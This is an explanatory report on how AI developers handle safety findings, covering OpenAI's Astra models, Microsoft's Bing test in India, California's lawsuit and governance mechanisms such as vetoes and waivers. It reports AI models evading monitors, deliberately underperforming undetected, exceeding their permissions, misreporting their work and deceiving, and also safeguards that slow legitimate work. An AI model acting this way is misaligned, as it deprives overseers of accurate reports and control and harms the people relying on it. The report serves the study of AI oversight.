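On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later tests strengthened the finding. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

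The evidence on safeguards was mixed. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the time in tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. The results still matter because monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on.

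OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. The framework does not specify them. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards and lists security practices for the High level only, so OpenAI still had to write the Critical standard when Astra's results arrived.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
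|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and described security requirements it had defined since the July breach |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run, after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
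| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI explained these steps in four posts, none of which identifies a dated, written standard for Critical models. The posts therefore don't show which standard the company applied to Astra or when it wrote that standard. The dates are clearest for the security requirements for development. Some existed by 7 August, because the company was already pausing work that did not meet them. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger ones "over the subsequent weeks" after the breach.

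The closest thing to a published standard for the release is a passage in the 1 September post, which says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the most serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes without authority. The passage gives no measurements for either aim. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the post reports only that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, not what rate was required. If jailbreak attempts were independent, someone who made eight of them would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Refusals are only one layer of protection, so this does not show that the release was wrong, but it does show why the refusal rate means little without the required rate.

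A fuller document may exist inside the company, since the framework requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards but not to publish them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it assessed Astra, so the standard may also be meant for the next version.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development as its rule required. It paused a significant number of Astra tasks but continued others under stricter controls. On a lenient reading, the duty to halt began only when OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. By then it considered the safeguards sufficient, so no halt was ever due. On a strict reading, the duty began on 7 August, because a company could otherwise avoid it by postponing the formal decision until its safeguards were ready. The lenient reading has some support from the framework's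 separate rule for models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, which requires extra safeguards during development but not a halt.

The four posts also do not identify who made the decision. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate should have made it after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI did not publish the decision-maker's name or the group's recommendation.

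OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had ever "broadly deployed". The standard version, however, refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and at first only a group of testers could use Astra for such work, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

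The slowdown was one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain about Astra's abilities. It had not done so when its testers had doubts about GPT-4o. But outsiders do not know what standard the safeguards had to meet, so they have to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards met it.

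### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on Monday 28 September, saying the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two main problems found in the tests. The model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than GPT-6 Astra. For a customer such as the retailer, these faults would make each other worse. If an agent pays a refund without authority and then reports that it only drafted the refund, the clerk has no reason to look for the payment.

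Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because a model that gives up less easily may also be more inclined to push past a limit. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that models need a balance between working independently and taking lazy shortcuts, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

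Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and communicating honestly about its work. OpenAI has not said publicly where that bar is. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches over deception, but Jain did not mention that promise when giving reasons for the decision. The Preparedness Framework may also have influenced the decision. It covers only severe harm, but it requires safeguards against a model's own misconduct if the model has dangerous cyber abilities.

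It is also unclear what kind of decision rule OpenAI used. Jain's "bar" sounds like a safety gate, but Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything involving safety and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). OpenAI may have weighed the gain in persistence against the loss in honesty and found the gain too small. Under that rule, a larger gain in the next model could make the same dishonesty acceptable.

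OpenAI later gave other explanations. Tom Duff Gordon, a vice-president who handles policy in Europe, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A failure to refuse usually means helping with a request the model should turn down, whereas Jain described a model that oversteps its authority on legitimate tasks. Both could be true, or Duff Gordon may have been using "refuse" loosely. A buyer could respond to the first problem with stricter rules for users and to the second with narrower permissions for the agent. In November, OpenAI wrote that it held back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed "more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation.

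That wording may reflect OpenAI's plans for the technology. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will use the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6. It intends to investigate what caused the problems and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. He wants evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests.

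Barez and two other researchers quoted there welcomed the cancellation but drew different lessons from it. Barez wants independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argues that talk of slowing down misses the point and that governments should set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it odd that anyone should debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders cannot check whether the fault was as serious as failing brakes, as his comparison assumes.

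Refusing this model may have been easier than refusing most, because customers still had other new products to buy. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company was also under unusual pressure. Mother Jones reported that it apologised that same Monday for intrusions into Australian government websites, and that Florida's attorney general was seeking an injunction to stop it developing new products without independently approved safety standards. A launch in October could have harmed the company for reasons that had little to do with the test results.

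Nobody outside OpenAI can yet weigh these explanations, because the public accounts do not give the model's scores, the pass marks or the name of the person who decided. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it.

### Microsoft's test of Bing in India

The oldest case dates from 2022, before any of the current frameworks existed. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and defined the levels of ability that would trigger a review. The board was supposed to review models that reached those levels before their first release or use in a product.

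In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had bypassed this board. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. If this is right, it is the clearest override of the four, because Microsoft ignored both its partner and a required approval.

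The public evidence that the test took place is stronger than the evidence that it lacked approval. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that Microsoft had apparently tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022. Futurism found that some Indian testers were complaining on a Microsoft forum by the end of that month, and a company spokesperson then seemed to confirm the earlier testing. The spokesperson's statement does not settle which model Microsoft used or whether the board had approved the test.

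Microsoft also states that the board reviewed GPT-4. This statement and The New Yorker's account could both be true if the board reviewed the model after the test in India and before the public launch. The companies would have to publish the review date to settle the question.

Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023. OpenAI had reportedly warned separately against rushing this launch too. Business Today (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted users, lied and sulked, and that Microsoft restricted its answers. The Indian testers had reported similar problems more than two months earlier, so the trial had served its purpose and Microsoft had time to respond. It is hard to know how much the company learned from those reports. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian trial or what it might have found there. The public also does not know who authorised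 the trial, or what the board would have recommended.

### The lawsuit in California

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It claims that the company broke its internal policies and continued tests and experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

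No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says publicly that it does the opposite. Duff Gordon told MPs that the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom", and in November the company wrote that its safety requirements slow its releases. Neither statement is a legal reply to the complaint.

Both sides could be largely right. The state's complaint is mainly about how OpenAI tests models inside the company, while OpenAI's best example concerns a release to customers. A company that is strict about what it sells can still be careless about what it runs in its own laboratories, and a launch review would not reveal that.

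The complaint also accuses OpenAI of frustrating the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the case continues, a court may order the company to hand over internal records, which could include evidence of disagreements over safety that never became public.

### What outsiders can learn from four cases

The cases show that a large developer can give up a planned launch for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They also show that a developer with experienced testers and good metrics can still release a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They cannot show how often companies follow or reject a warning.

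The public learned of each decision for a particular reason. Users could see that GPT-4o had changed, so OpenAI had to explain itself. With GPT-6 Astra, it announced a slowdown, which made it look careful. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's officials have since cited it in the company's favour. The claim about the board in India relies on internal documents and interviews that reporters published more than three years later. Outsiders will rarely hear about it if a company quietly drops a weak model before announcing it, or overrules a reviewer and nothing goes wrong.

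Uneven disclosure can badly distort the picture. Suppose reviewers object to 50 launches, and the companies cancel 20 and go ahead with 30. If half of the cancellations become public but only one in ten of the overrides does, outsiders will see ten cancellations and three overrides, and conclude that companies follow their reviewers' advice 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The distortion could also go the other way, because journalists and prosecutors look for overrides and former employees may be more willing to talk about them.

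The causes of the cancellation are just as hard to identify. OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches over deception, and 16 months later it held back a deceptive model. The promise may have led to that decision, but the company also had other new models to offer, and a series of security incidents had angered politicians. To separate these causes, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI decided in quieter months, including its decisions to release updates that its testers disliked.

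## Keeping a safety finding from being overridden

Outsiders rarely learn how a company treated a warning, so much depends on its internal rules. Some rules stop one person from overriding a safety finding, while others only ensure that somebody else hears about it.

Suppose the supplier of agent B retires the model the retailer approved in November, a week before the biggest sale of the year. The evaluator tests the new version on 3,000 requests and finds 24 severe violations. The observed rate is 0.8%, but the upper bound is about 1.1%, so the new version fails the 1% gate and may only draft decisions for clerks. The head of customer service wants agent B to keep paying refunds during the sale, when the clerks cannot keep up. Allowing this would override the safety finding, which is tempting because the new version missed the gate narrowly.

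### Who has to prove what

The simplest protection is a rule that forbids a launch until someone has shown that it is safe. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight shows what can happen when someone must instead prove that a launch is unsafe in order to stop it.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the freezing temperatures in the forecast would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal in the hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, they wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest earlier launch.

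NASA managers challenged this advice. They pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F, and the engineers could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

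Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Normally, he said, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready. Nobody had evidence that the joints would work below freezing, so the normal rule would have delayed the launch. The launch went ahead under the reversed rule because the engineers couldn't prove that the joints would fail.

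The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Nobody compared them with the undamaged flights, as the Commission later did. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300. People who have to prove danger overnight may not have time to find the right comparison.

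Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but blocking sales by default can clearly keep useful products from people.

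Managers can bypass a default by lowering the standard of proof or renaming the launch. For example, the head of customer service might call using the new agent B during the sale a "trial". The retailer's rule should therefore cover any use that can affect a real customer, whatever it is called.

### A veto outside the product line

A veto works best when its holder does not report to anyone who wants to launch. Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, because a senior NASA official had said he would not launch against its advice. NASA never overruled this advice but questioned it until Thiokol, which depended on NASA's business, changed it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed instead.

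A company has to prevent managers from pressuring the person with sign-off authority or finding someone more willing to sign. It can name that person in advance, let only the board replace them, and keep their original advice on file if they change it. The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is separate from the company's product organization. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is some of the best evidence that such a body can slow a release, although it leaves out which models the committee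 delayed and why. The advocacy group still doubts that the committee is as independent as OpenAI's restructuring agreements were meant to make it.

### A release system that waits for approval

Software can enforce a veto. The reviewer approves one exact version of an agent, and the release system blocks any other version from starting. At the retailer, the payment system could withhold credentials from each version of B until the safety reviewer approved it. Then the head of customer service could not launch the new version by telling an engineer that approval was on its way.

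Administrators can usually bypass such a lock, and they need a way to do so in an emergency. The retailer could require two people from different departments to start an emergency bypass, which would automatically alert the executive who signs and expire after 24 hours. Anyone on duty should also be able to stop an agent without approval, since a lock that delays a shutdown would make the company less safe.

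In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used surveys to compare how software teams approve changes. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed no less often. The surveys cannot establish cause, and most software changes are easier to undo than a stolen payment. Still, the results suggest that requiring sign-off adds little if the person giving it has not examined the evidence.

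### Waivers with reasons and an expiry date

Rules sometimes produce bad results, and a company that allows no exceptions encourages people to make them secretly. A waiver permits an override openly. It names the failed requirement, the reasons for the override, the person who accepted the risk and the date the permission ends. A register of all current waivers shows how many there are.

The retailer's executive might let the new version of B pay refunds of up to $30 during the ten-day sale. If B handles 40,000 requests and its violation rate is at the upper bound, it will make about 450 unauthorised payments, costing at most $13,500. The waiver would record this figure and the safety reviewer's objection. After ten days, the payment system would withdraw B's access, and only the board could extend it. The executive could still refuse the waiver if temporary clerks would solve the problem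 at a reasonable price.

NASA's experience shows why a waiver needs to be widely reported and have an end date. In July 1985, after serious O-ring damage, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for approving Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Each safe return may also have made the next waiver seem more reasonable, although the O-rings had not improved.

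The problem persisted until at least 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost. The inquiry into the loss counted 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Many of the waivers were probably unavoidable, because some parts could not be redesigned. But when three-quarters of the most critical parts have waivers, people can no longer use them to identify the unusual risks.

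### The US federal rules for high-impact AI

The US government's rules for its own AI include a detailed waiver system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set these rules in memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. They apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. National security systems are exempt.

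Agencies must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal and seek feedback. Agencies had one year to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless they grant a waiver.

| Question | Rule in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
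| Who may waive? | The agency's own Chief AI Officer, in coordination with other relevant officials |
| What can the officer waive? | One or more of the minimum practices, for a specific system |
| On what grounds? | Following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations |
| What must the officer write? | A determination that rests on a risk assessment of that system in its setting |
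| Who keeps track? | The officer keeps a central record, reassesses waivers after significant changes and reports them to OMB |
| What does the public see? | A summary of each waiver and its justification |
| How can it end? | The officer can revoke it at any time |

The first ground covers cases where caution would be dangerous. For example, an agency might need software to predict a wildfire's path before the agency has finished the impact assessment. The second ground is looser, because the agency judges which operations are critical and how much delay is unacceptable. Even so, the retailer's head of customer service would have to show that the shop could not function without B during the sale, and saving money would not be enough.

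The system's main weakness is that Chief AI Officers grant the waivers. The memorandum also makes them responsible for promoting the use of AI in their agencies, so they have a reason to approve waivers. Reports to OMB partly compensate for this, but a waiver can take effect without OMB's agreement.

An agency may also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that an AI system's output is only one input to an official's decision, since the system may then not count as high-impact. That description may be accurate, or the official may approve whatever the system recommends. The memorandum also exempts some pilots from the minimum practices if they are small, short and centrally tracked. An assessment of how strict an agency is should therefore cover its pilots and the systems it classified as lower-impact, as well as its waivers. Agencies' yearly public inventories of AI uses make part of this assessment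 possible.

### Telling the board and protecting people who object

A company can require that its board be notified automatically whenever someone overrides a safety finding. The notice should go out before the agent is deployed and include the reviewer's own words, because otherwise the manager who ordered the override would be the one describing the disagreement to the board. NASA had no such rule in 1986. The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected.

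Notifying the board does not oblige it to act, and directors who receive 50 notices a month will probably stop reading them. The retailer could limit notices to failed gates and rejected advice. It could also delay the launch by two working days to give directors time to call a meeting.

Employees need protection if they are to report what the formal notice leaves out. After McDonald testified about the Challenger launch, Thiokol reduced his responsibilities. It restored them after Congress objected, and he then led the redesign of the booster joints.

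OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make colleagues more reluctant to speak to outside assessors.

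California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the authorities or within the company if they see a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. However, an engineer who merely thinks a test was too short may not have seen a danger that meets the law's definition, and a quarterly report may reach directors after the launch.

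### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company it examines for promotion. But until recently, developers often gave assessors a nearly finished model and little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen lists test periods of about one to two weeks. A serious finding so late in development threatens an announced launch and may come too late to prevent harm. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

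The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside assessment but is voluntary. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro reports that the company linked them to the accord. Anthropic had announced its own arrangements a month earlier.

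| Assessor and developer | Task | Control over publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of trial-and-error training | OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but accepts access and computing |
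| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own tests for deception and similar faults | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto over findings; narrow redactions | As above |
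| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear |

All of these assessors can report, but none appears to have the power to block a release. OpenAI's earlier *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments as helping to inform the company's deployment decisions. An assessor's influence therefore depends on who reads the report and when. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provides for an unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes about access that executives have not settled. If the committee insisted on reading such reports before each major release, the reports could have much of the effect of a veto. But the six-week pilot examines test methods, and its schedule does not depend on any release.

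Payment is only one source of dependence. Transluce works without pay, and METR declines payment for all its risk assessments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had paid some testers and that payment did not depend on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. But even an unpaid assessor needs the developer to grant access, and may want to be invited back.

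The arguments since November have been mostly about access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what the company refuses, but OpenAI decides. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the lack of access to internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

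Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the investigation, including the choice of some assessors. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but some assessors make similar points. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

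Anthropic gives METR more freedom than its other outside assessors. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Other assessors start with narrower access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval to publish.

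A developer that wants useful criticism has to give assessors time and staff as well as documents, because more access does not guarantee that they will understand what they see. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

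### Legal duties

Laws can make an override costly even when everyone inside the company agrees to it. Three of them now require large developers to write down how they manage severe risks:

| Law | When it applies | Duty that affects a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
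| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report when releasing a new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to the retailer's gate. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and proceeds with a model only if the risk is acceptable. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. The signatory still chooses its own criteria, so it could set them loosely. But under the Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model,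 and can fine it for not complying.

SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework, but it does not require developers to get approval for a release or meet a particular safety standard. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Penalising companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less. If a framework says that the company "may consider" delaying a dangerous model, the company can release the model without breaking the framework.

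New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach instead. Illinois SB 315 adds required audits, which can catch a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it, but can do much less when the framework is too vague to violate.

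The size of the penalties matters too. For a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be about 0.01% of the developer's turnover, probably less than the company would lose by delaying a major release for a day. Publicity and legal costs may deter it more than the fine.

### What the safeguards cost

A reviewer with a veto can delay B's deployment indefinitely by always asking for one more test, without ever refusing. OpenAI bans filibusters by its advisory group to prevent this. A deadline helps, provided that the reviewer must decide by then and missing the deadline does not automatically approve the agent.

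Review deadlines also carry risk. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the last two months before a regulatory deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration disputed some of the data. The retailer could give its reviewer ten working days, allow one extension if the reviewer names a missing test, and let the executive see how often the reviewer uses extensions. If the reviewer still cannot decide, the agent stays in its present role.

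It can also be unclear who is responsible when many people have to agree. The Challenger launch went through several levels of review, and the officials at the top relied on those below to tell them about serious problems. The retailer divides the questions between the safety reviewer and the executive, so if B fails, the company can identify whose judgement was wrong.

A company acting alone has a harder time answering the objection that a cautious company falls behind its rivals. One answer is the shared capability limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026, which would stop every leading developer at the same point. According to Anews, the limits would restrict how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits could change as safeguards improve.

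The proposal is specific enough to name perplexity as one of its measures. The commentator thezvi called OpenAI's release of data on its models' perplexity an "excellent sign".

Comparing perplexity and enforcing the limits are both difficult, and a leading developer may favour limits that suit its own models. Critics of its agreements with the assessors can also point to Altman's September pledge, which Korbak called an "overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". If a company can shrink a public promise within two months, its rivals have little reason to give up a lead in return for another promise from it. Common thresholds would be more credible if an outside body could inspect every developer and penalise those that exceeded them.

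Each mechanism has at least one weak point, and a company can often protect it with another mechanism:

| Mechanism | How people get round it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default | Call the launch a trial, or lower the standard of proof | Cover every use that affects real people; fix the standard in advance |
| Independent veto | Press the holder to change their advice, or find another signatory | Name the holder in advance; let only the board replace them |
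| Locked release system | Use an administrator's bypass | Require two people, an alert and a time limit |
| Written waiver | Renew it until it becomes routine | Automatic expiry, a register and a more senior signature for renewal |
| Notice to the board | Send it late or soften the objection | Attach the reviewer's own words and delay the launch |
| Protection for objectors | Dismiss them for another stated reason | A channel to directors and legal protection |
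| Outside assessor | Restrict access, redact findings or launch before the report | Publish refusals of access; send the full report to the board before launch |
| Legal duty | Write a vague framework, or treat the fine as a cost | Measurable criteria, audits and fines that grow with turnover |
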